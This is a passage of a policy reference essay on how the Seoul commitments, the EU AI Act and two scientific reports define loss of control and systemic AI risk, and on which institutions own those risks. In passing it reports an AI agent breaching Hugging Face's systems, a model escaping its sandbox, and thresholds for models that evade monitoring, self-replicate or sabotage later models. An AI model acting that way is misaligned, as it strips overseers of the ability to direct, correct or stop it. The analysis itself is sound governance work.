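# Defining loss of control and catastrophic AI risk precisely enough to assign responsibility

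## What an owner is and what a definition must tell it

Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large harm from AI systems, however that harm comes about. Governments, AI companies and scientists warn of both. They also use similar-sounding terms that cover different things, such as severe risk, intolerable risk and systemic risk.

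Differences between definitions matter once somebody has to act on a warning. An owner is an institution that has a stated duty to act on a risk and that others can hold to account if it does not. Its mandate is the legal or agreed text that sets its tasks, its powers and their limits. If a mandate covers "loss of control" but nobody can say which events count, the owner cannot know when to start work, and no court or parliament can show that it failed.

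Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no common one that policymakers could act on. They expect that without one, people will raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control and fail to recognise early warning signs. The definitions they found vary widely. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which covers ordinary software bugs unless the definition's closing words about harm to humanity apply to every item in its list. The Gladstone Action Plan, a policy proposal, reserves the term for a system that escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. The term already has other meanings in aviation, where it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and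 in cybersecurity, where it can refer to unauthorised access to personal data.

In February 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked in a written question what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for loss-of-control scenarios. The AI minister's answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described the AI Security Institute's research into capabilities that could help AI evade human control, and a funding consortium that is distributing up to £27 million for work on alignment. It did not name a body that would take the lead. Eight days earlier a Cabinet Office reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), had confirmed that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. A risk register normally lists an owner beside each risk, so somebody in the department may well own this one, but owning a register entry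 is a much smaller job than leading a response.

The institution responsible for an event can also change during the response. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The event had looked like a crime for the police to handle, but now it looked like a failure of a developer's own controls, and it is far less clear who should handle that. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that only a day before the announcement, OpenAI had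 described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A disagreement over which institution's mandate, if any, covers such a case is a boundary dispute.

### Basic terms

Most of the warnings concern general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream systems. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A drafter who borrows this definition also takes on the exclusion, which leaves it unclear whether the definition covers a pre-release model that escapes from a sandbox. An AI system combines one or more models with the other components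 that make them usable, such as a chat interface.

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) use "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under this definition, a model can drop out of the category because a rival has released a better one, even though the first model's abilities, including dangerous ones, haven't changed.

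A developer makes AI and a deployer puts it to use. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), defines a developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. The AI Act's nearest term, "provider", is narrower. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and also places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The Act defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. If a hospital runs a triage assistant that a firm built on another company's model, the hospital is a deployer, the firm is a downstream provider, and the company that trained and sells the model is a provider. The report's glossary has no entry for "deployer", but it doesn't need one because the report assigns no duties.

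A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, such as injury or loss of life. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The Act and the *International AI Safety Report* define risk in nearly the same words, and neither defines harm. "Combines" also leaves open how to weigh probability against severity. If we multiply them, a one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths equals the certainty of ten deaths. The word "risk" alone does not distinguish these two cases, although they call for quite different institutions, the first for years of prevention and the second for an emergency service.

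Misuse, malfunction and loss of control describe how harm comes about. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. They classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability. If an agent breaks into a company's network because a criminal instructed it to, that is misuse. If its operator asked for something harmless and it broke in anyway, that is a malfunction. If nobody can then stop it, loss of control may describe either case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) allows for this overlap by counting a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system among the routes to loss of control. If a mandate gave misuse to the police and malfunctions to a safety regulator, both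 or neither would be responsible for such a case.

### What ownership can consist of

At a minimum, an owner watches the risk by keeping a list, running tests and raising an alarm. It may instead set limits, such as the thresholds for intolerable risk that the Seoul signatories promised to fix. It may have the power to order a halt, or it may lead the response once an event is under way, deciding who disconnects what and who informs the public. One body can hold several of these jobs, and its mandate has to specify which. Ownership is separate from liability, so a developer may have to pay for damage without having any duty to watch for the next case. A regulator can also own a risk that it did nothing to create.

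How exact a definition must be depends on its use, as two articles of the AI Act show. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets a scientific panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons, and an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a decision by at least a simple majority. The alert allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter but does not itself stop anything. If the panel is wrong, officials will have spent time on a harmless model, and its provider may have had to answer some questions. Suspicion is a sensible standard for this purpose because a panel that waited for proof would miss the early signs.

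A mistaken halt does much more harm. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider about to lose a product its customers depend on will contest every loose word. The Commission may also request mitigation measures, but only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Oddly, the article doesn't apply that test to a recall, which it requires only to be "necessary and appropriate". Because the article omits a tighter definition, whoever has to defend the recall will need to supply one.

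A watcher's definition can also be too loose, because people would soon stop reading alerts from a panel that sent them about everything. Both articles use the word "may", so they grant powers, not duties. Anyone who wants to blame an institution for doing nothing has to find a duty, worded as "shall", elsewhere in its mandate.

### The four texts

Four texts supply most of the vocabulary in this field.

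| Text | Author and date | Legal force | Purpose | Key term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen AI companies, May 2024; others joined later | None; voluntary | Company frameworks for managing severe risks | Severe risk; intolerable risk |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | European Parliament and Council, June 2024; amended July 2026 | Binding law | Duties for providers, powers for the Commission | Systemic risk |
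| International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues, second edition, February 2026 | None | Scientific evidence for policymakers | Loss of control |
| Singapore Consensus | Casper and Mindermann among the lead writers, with over 100 contributors; second edition, July 2026 | None | Priorities for technical safety research | Loss of control |

Only the EU rules are law. The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the AI Act, but the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the wording of the definitions of "general-purpose AI model", "high-impact capabilities" or "systemic risk". Several large developers have signed the Code of Practice that accompanies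 the Act, but it is not binding.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments assigned work to themselves. Each promised to publish a safety framework and, in the words of the UK government's summary, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

Neither scientific text was meant to support a mandate. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they warn twice that their "systemic risk" differs from the EU's. They use the term for risks from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as disruption of labour markets. Casper and Mindermann call the Singapore Consensus "not a policy document", exclude research on AI policy from its scope, and say that their glossary fixes only their own usage. If a sentence from either text fails in a statute, the fault lies with the drafter who put it there. Scientists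 can also revise their wording whenever they like. The first edition of the Consensus, Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes itself as a living document, and the second edition removed a reference to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, from the definition of loss of control. That edit hardly matters in a research agenda, but in a law it could change who owes a duty.

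### Seven questions for any definition

Seven questions serve as the test for all four texts and for any new definition. They were written for this reference, and no legislature or standards body has adopted them. The third and fourth draw on Stix and colleagues, who sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence. "Any" is an acceptable answer to some of the questions if the drafter writes it down.

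1. What kind of event does the definition cover? A worrying test result, an escape from a sandbox, a fatal accident and a slow transfer of decisions to machines could all pass for loss of control, and few institutions have the skills for more than one or two of them.
2. Caused by what? The definition may require a malfunction, or include misuse, or ignore the cause altogether. An owner that must first establish the cause will start late, as the first five days of the Hugging Face case suggest.
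3. How severe must it be? The severity floor is the smallest harm that a definition counts. A floor of one death and a floor of thousands produce very different caseloads.
4. How reversible is it? Persistence means how hard it is to stop the system and the harm it has set going. Staff may be able to shut down one agent within the hour, while another has already copied itself to machines that nobody can find.
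5. Does the duty begin before harm or after it? The trigger is the observable fact or official decision that sets the duty in motion. An early trigger brings the danger of useless or damaging measures and a late one leaves people exposed, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".
6. Who decides that an event meets the definition? It might be the developer, a regulator, a panel of experts or a court, and they will not always agree.
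7. Who takes what falls outside it? A residual clause gives an owner the cases that no other mandate covers.

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is a convenient test case. It covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The severity threshold is low, since one death is enough, as is serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Reversibility matters only for disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be serious and irreversible, so a three-day blackout that engineers fully repair would not qualify under that heading. Because the incident must lead to harm, a near miss does not count. The definition leaves the sixth and seventh questions open, because it doesn't specify which body declares an incident serious or which body handles the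 rest. Drafters can settle both points in other articles, but an agency that had only the definition could recognise a serious incident without knowing whether it was responsible for handling it.

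## Severe and intolerable risk in the Seoul commitments

The companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, making them the earliest of the four texts. The commitments consist of an opening paragraph, eight numbered clauses and a few closing definitions. The same companies decide what the key terms mean.

### The eight clauses

The opening paragraph requires each company's safety framework to be "focused on severe risks" and sets the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025, as the deadline. The document does not define "severe", although the closing paragraph in AGORA's copy defines "frontier AI" and "home governments".

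Under clause I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards limit the risks from foreseeable use and misuse.

Under clause II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The clause does not specify who decides that a risk is intolerable. The law firm Freshfields takes it to be the company, and clause IV supports this reading, because it allows work to continue if the companies "assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. Companies should seek input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, explain how they chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The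 thresholds should also align with international agreements that bind the home government. This could matter for chemical weapons, which a treaty bans, but no treaty sets a limit for loss of control.

Clause III covers safeguards, and clause IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

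Under these clauses, a company has to consider the model without adequate safeguards to determine whether a risk would be intolerable, and it has to estimate the risk with safeguards in place to determine whether it must stop. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but a filter blocks nearly all such requests. The company can keep selling that model as long as it considers the filter adequate, and the document doesn't define "adequately" either.

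The remaining clauses concern investment, internal responsibilities and transparency. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Under Clause VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders do. The document ends with a requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This rules out a threshold as loose as "unacceptable danger" but doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment.

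### What the governments promised

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued a separate agreement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Chinese company Zhipu signed the company commitments, but China did not sign the ministerial statement, although Chinese officials took part in the day's discussions.

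The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also have the capability or propensity to evade human oversight, for instance by circumventing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The weapons example leaves out help to a government's weapons programme. The oversight example comes close to describing loss of control, and its inclusion of propensity means it covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The ministers didn't specify how large either risk must be to count as severe.

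The two documents also use "severe" differently. The companies start with severe risks and set a threshold above which those risks become intolerable. The ministers wanted thresholds for when a risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they won't release a model, and countries would work together on where risks become severe. If the governments had done this, every company's limit would have rested on a common definition.

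The British press release announced that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers had planned only to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The 28 signatories did not make any institution responsible for drafting the proposals.

The closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 notes the voluntary commitments made at Seoul but contains no thresholds. Britain and the United States, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign it. The declaration that followed the New Delhi summit in February 2026 contains no thresholds either.

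According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has since revived the idea by calling for agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but did not specify the exact threshold.

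### How the companies filled the gap

The companies had no shared threshold, so each wrote its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. That is a fair response to a voluntary promise, but the count doesn't show whether the companies' thresholds are comparable. Documents from four of the signatories show how much the thresholds differ.

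| Document | Term | Size of harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Tracks AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Severe harm; systemic risk | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from one incident | Inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
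| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No figure; examples are existential threats and fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Severe harm | No figure | Reasoning and stealth that could let a model undermine human control |
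| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Catastrophic outcome | No figure | No category |

OpenAI appears twice because it uses two definitions. The *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy, and when OpenAI signed in Seoul, its head of global affairs cited it as an example of the practices the commitments should spread. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, so the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for deaths is at least 40 times higher than the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s, and its monetary threshold is at least 200 times higher. An accident that killed 300 people and did little other damage would count as severe harm only under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

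OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. It tells readers of the compliance document that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the compliance document, it called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A journalist checking whether OpenAI had kept its Seoul promise would probably have to use the higher figure.

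The lower figure is not quite a minimum level of harm. OpenAI defines systemic risk as including risks of severe harm, "including" those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that the second "including" allows smaller harms to count too. A drafter who wants a minimum should write "means" instead.

The same document treats loss of control more explicitly than any other in the table. OpenAI counts as loss of control a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and also autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It describes three tiers of capability. At tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. At tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and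 monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. They are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul requirement that outsiders or insiders be able to assess a breach, because a model that had reached tier 2 could conceal that it had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning and leaves statutory figures to separate compliance documents. It comes closest to giving a number in a footnote to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The loss-of-control threshold applies once AI systems that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to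 irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects this to concern AI companies first, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors. Under this wording, sabotage counts even if nobody dies and the catastrophe never comes. It would be very hard to establish afterwards, because someone would have to show that the odds had changed.

Google DeepMind's threshold also applies before any harm occurs. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 both companies could say they had a framework on severe risks, but Meta's did not cover the ministers' second example of a severe risk.

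### Thresholds that moved

The signatories agreed in the opening paragraph of the commitments that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they tell the public and give reasons. They have used this provision often.

OpenAI had at first ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it said in its April 2025 revision that it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also stopped treating manipulation as a risk to test for before release, and instead addressed it through its terms of service and monitoring. Harmful manipulation returned as a category in the 2026 compliance document, where OpenAI describes its approach as still exploratory.

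In August 2026, after testing a forthcoming model, Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later it said that it was rewriting the framework. It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

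Anthropic's changes bear more directly on loss of control. Under its 2023 policy, a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously was a threshold that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, five months after the ministers named the same ability as a possible severe risk, Anthropic made it a checkpoint that triggers more testing instead. The company had come to believe that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards.

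Anthropic's promise to pause has also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace.

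Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. This policy is hard to reconcile with the end of clause IV, which has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's best defence is the sentence in the commitments that allows approaches to evolve, since Anthropic published its reasons for the change. But if that sentence covers the promise to stop, a signatory can give up any part of the commitments by explaining why.

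Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a limit that others can check. A company would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. That means two years' progress in one, so if capabilities normally grow by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, the threshold is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic (2026) clarified this definition in April after readers noticed that the February wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

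On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found this determination in an amended share-sale filing but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also thought this model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

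Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. It considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved thought it more likely that it had not. Because of redactions, METR could not share some material, including the forecasts for future models, which matter most to a decision based on expectations.

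It is also unclear what the determination requires Anthropic to do. The policy lists security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports as the company's plan at this threshold. The promises to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic says that the company as a whole has met the threshold but its newest released model has not.

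### Whether companies should set the limits

Companies learn what their models can do before regulators do. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, before any regulator could have run its own tests. Companies can also correct a bad definition quickly. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026, when a legislature would probably not have amended a law even once. Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, so a number fixed by law in 2024 might well have measured the wrong thing. Lawmakers have also drawn on company frameworks, including, according to GovAI, in California's and New York's laws and the EU AI Act.

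The objection is that the company taking the risk decides how much is too much, while it profits from going ahead and other people bear most of the harm. Competition makes this worse, because OpenAI's 2025 revision and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite both made the company's limits depend partly on what rivals do, and a risk does not become more tolerable to the public when a second company takes it. Vague standards add to the problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for "High" capability "super vague" because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without specifying what level of assurance would suffice.

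Developers' superior knowledge of their own models is also limited. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to the chief scientist's account as reported by Constantin.

Companies have sometimes applied their rules cautiously even when they could have loosened them. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly critical when it could have waited for firmer proof, and Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of expectations. But nobody could have compelled either company to do this. Companies' knowledge and speed are good reasons to let them do the measuring, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how many deaths the public should risk, because that is not a technical question.

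Some of the people closest to the commitments accept this. Yoshua Bengio, welcoming them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and the Seoul commitments rely only on their being willing.

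### The seven questions

1. What kind of event? The commitments cover a risk that a frontier model poses, which in practice usually means a test result or an expert judgement. They set out no procedure for an accident already under way, so they would have given little guidance during the Hugging Face breach.
2. Caused by what? Any cause will do. Clause I mentions foreseeable use and misuse, and nothing excludes malfunction or loss of control.
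3. How severe? "Severe" has no floor. The company supplies one or, like Anthropic, declines to give a figure.
4. How reversible? The commitments set no condition. A company may add one, as Anthropic does with its reference to irreversible sabotage.
5. Before harm or after it? Before. The duty to follow the stated process begins when risks meet or exceed the company's threshold, and the duty to stop begins when safeguards cannot bring them below it.
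6. Who decides? The company does, at every step. Governments and other outsiders may contribute, but they have no vote and no right to see the evidence.
7. Who takes the rest? Nobody. A risk that a company does not consider severe has no owner under the commitments, and neither does a dangerous model that has fallen behind the frontier.

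## Systemic risk in the EU rules for general-purpose AI

The Seoul commitments rely on each company's own judgement, but under the AI Act the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" both to determine which models carry the heaviest duties and to describe the dangers that their providers must look for. Each use has a different test, so a provider can owe these extra duties for a model in which nobody has found any danger.

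### Article 3(65), element by element

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model to the firms that build on it and the people who use the result.

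Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition ranks models against each other and doesn't specify any particular ability, such as writing malware or evading monitoring. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of systemic risk appears circular at first glance. A risk is systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has those capabilities. A model can therefore be classified this way without anyone identifying an actual risk.

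"Specific to" is the hardest phrase to apply. Read strictly, it excludes any danger that weaker models also pose. For example, if only the three best models can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but dozens of ordinary models can do so two years later, the danger has grown but is no longer systemic on the strict reading. Recital 110 of the AI Act supports a looser reading, on which the risk only has to increase with a model's capabilities and reach. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and create no duties of their own.) Its examples include bias and disinformation, which much weaker models can also spread.

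The definition includes a market condition because the EU adopted the Act under its power to regulate the single market. The condition rarely excludes much, since a disaster that killed many Europeans, such as a pandemic, would also disrupt trade. But it might exclude a disaster elsewhere. If a model contributed to a mass poisoning on another continent and the EU market carried on as usual, its provider could argue that the risk had not been systemic. The definition also refers to reach, but a model's popularity alone is not enough, even if it has half a billion users, because a risk, as the Act defines it, needs some prospect of harm.

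The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" lets a duty begin before anyone is hurt, but it excludes harms that no one could reasonably have foreseen. This makes it hard to apply to loss of control, because the most serious scenarios have no precedent and experts disagree about which of them anyone could foresee. The value chain condition suits a flaw that spreads from one model into thousands of applications, but it is a poor fit for a model that escapes from its developer's own servers and harms people without any customer passing it on. The Commission could reply that the risk only has to be capable of spreading through the value chain, and that a developer usually intends to sell the model or one much like it.

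None of this specifies how much harm makes a risk systemic. Elsewhere, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of "large-scale harm", a phrase that does not appear in Article 3(65). Recital 110 comes closest to indicating a scale, with its example of a chain reaction that could affect up to a whole city, community or field of activity. This gives the upper end of the example but sets no minimum severity.

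Article 3 doesn't define loss of control either. The recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and, separately, the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. It presents these as risks that international approaches have identified so far, and its list is explicitly not exhaustive.

### Which models are covered

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

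A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the 10^25 threshold at about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25). The European Commission's *Recital 111* also counts the computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

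Training computation is useful to a drafter because the provider knows the figure, often before training starts, and two engineers who count it will get roughly the same answer. But it is a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from a smaller training run, and the count leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers questions, which can make the model considerably more capable. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original number.

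Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it must prove this, and the Commission must reject insufficiently substantiated arguments. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a successful argument ends the extra duties only once the provider hears of the decision. A provider whose argument fails has owed them since the model crossed the threshold.

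This procedure partly solves a problem with the Seoul definition, under which a dangerous model is no longer covered once rivals overtake it. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities also moves with the frontier, but the compute threshold does not. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations stays in the category until its provider persuades the Commission to remove it.

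The Commission designates models using criteria in an annex, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. It may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

These rules do not cover some dangerous models. A narrow model that designs proteins might help somebody make a pathogen, but the Commission cannot designate it under these articles if it lacks the "significant generality" required of a general-purpose model. In the Commission's view, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, so the person who does it would normally owe none of these duties.

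The Act excludes research models until they reach the market, but the Commission counts some internal use as being on the market. This applies if a developer uses a model internally for processes essential to a product or service for others, or if that internal use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes a company's production code could well count as being on the market before any customer has access to it.

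### Which risks a provider must assess

Providers of covered models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. Most of the detail on how to do so is in a voluntary document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter for the Commission. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by other adequate means, but following the Code isn't conclusive proof.

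A signatory first lists the risks its model might pose, using the types in Appendix 1. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises these types as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The signatory then checks each risk against the appendix's essential characteristics, which repeat Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale through the value chain. The appendix also lists features that contribute to a risk being systemic, such as speed and difficulty of reversal, but doesn't require them.

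Four risks skip this filter. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, every signatory must always assess them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence, such as help with large attacks on critical systems
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so the definition covers a model that follows instructions well but that nobody can switch off. It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed, but doesn't require any of them. It also sets no minimum duration for the loss or minimum amount of resulting damage, and readers disagree about whether it covers everyday failures.

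Under the Code, signatories in doubtful cases should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. They should therefore consider severity, market impact and spread, which the appendix's definition of loss of control omits. A chatbot that ignores a stop button for ten seconds would probably not meet those criteria, although the definition's wording alone might cover it.

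The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories should consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Loss of control often depends on these factors, since a model without tools or network access has few ways to resist human control.

### How the list changed

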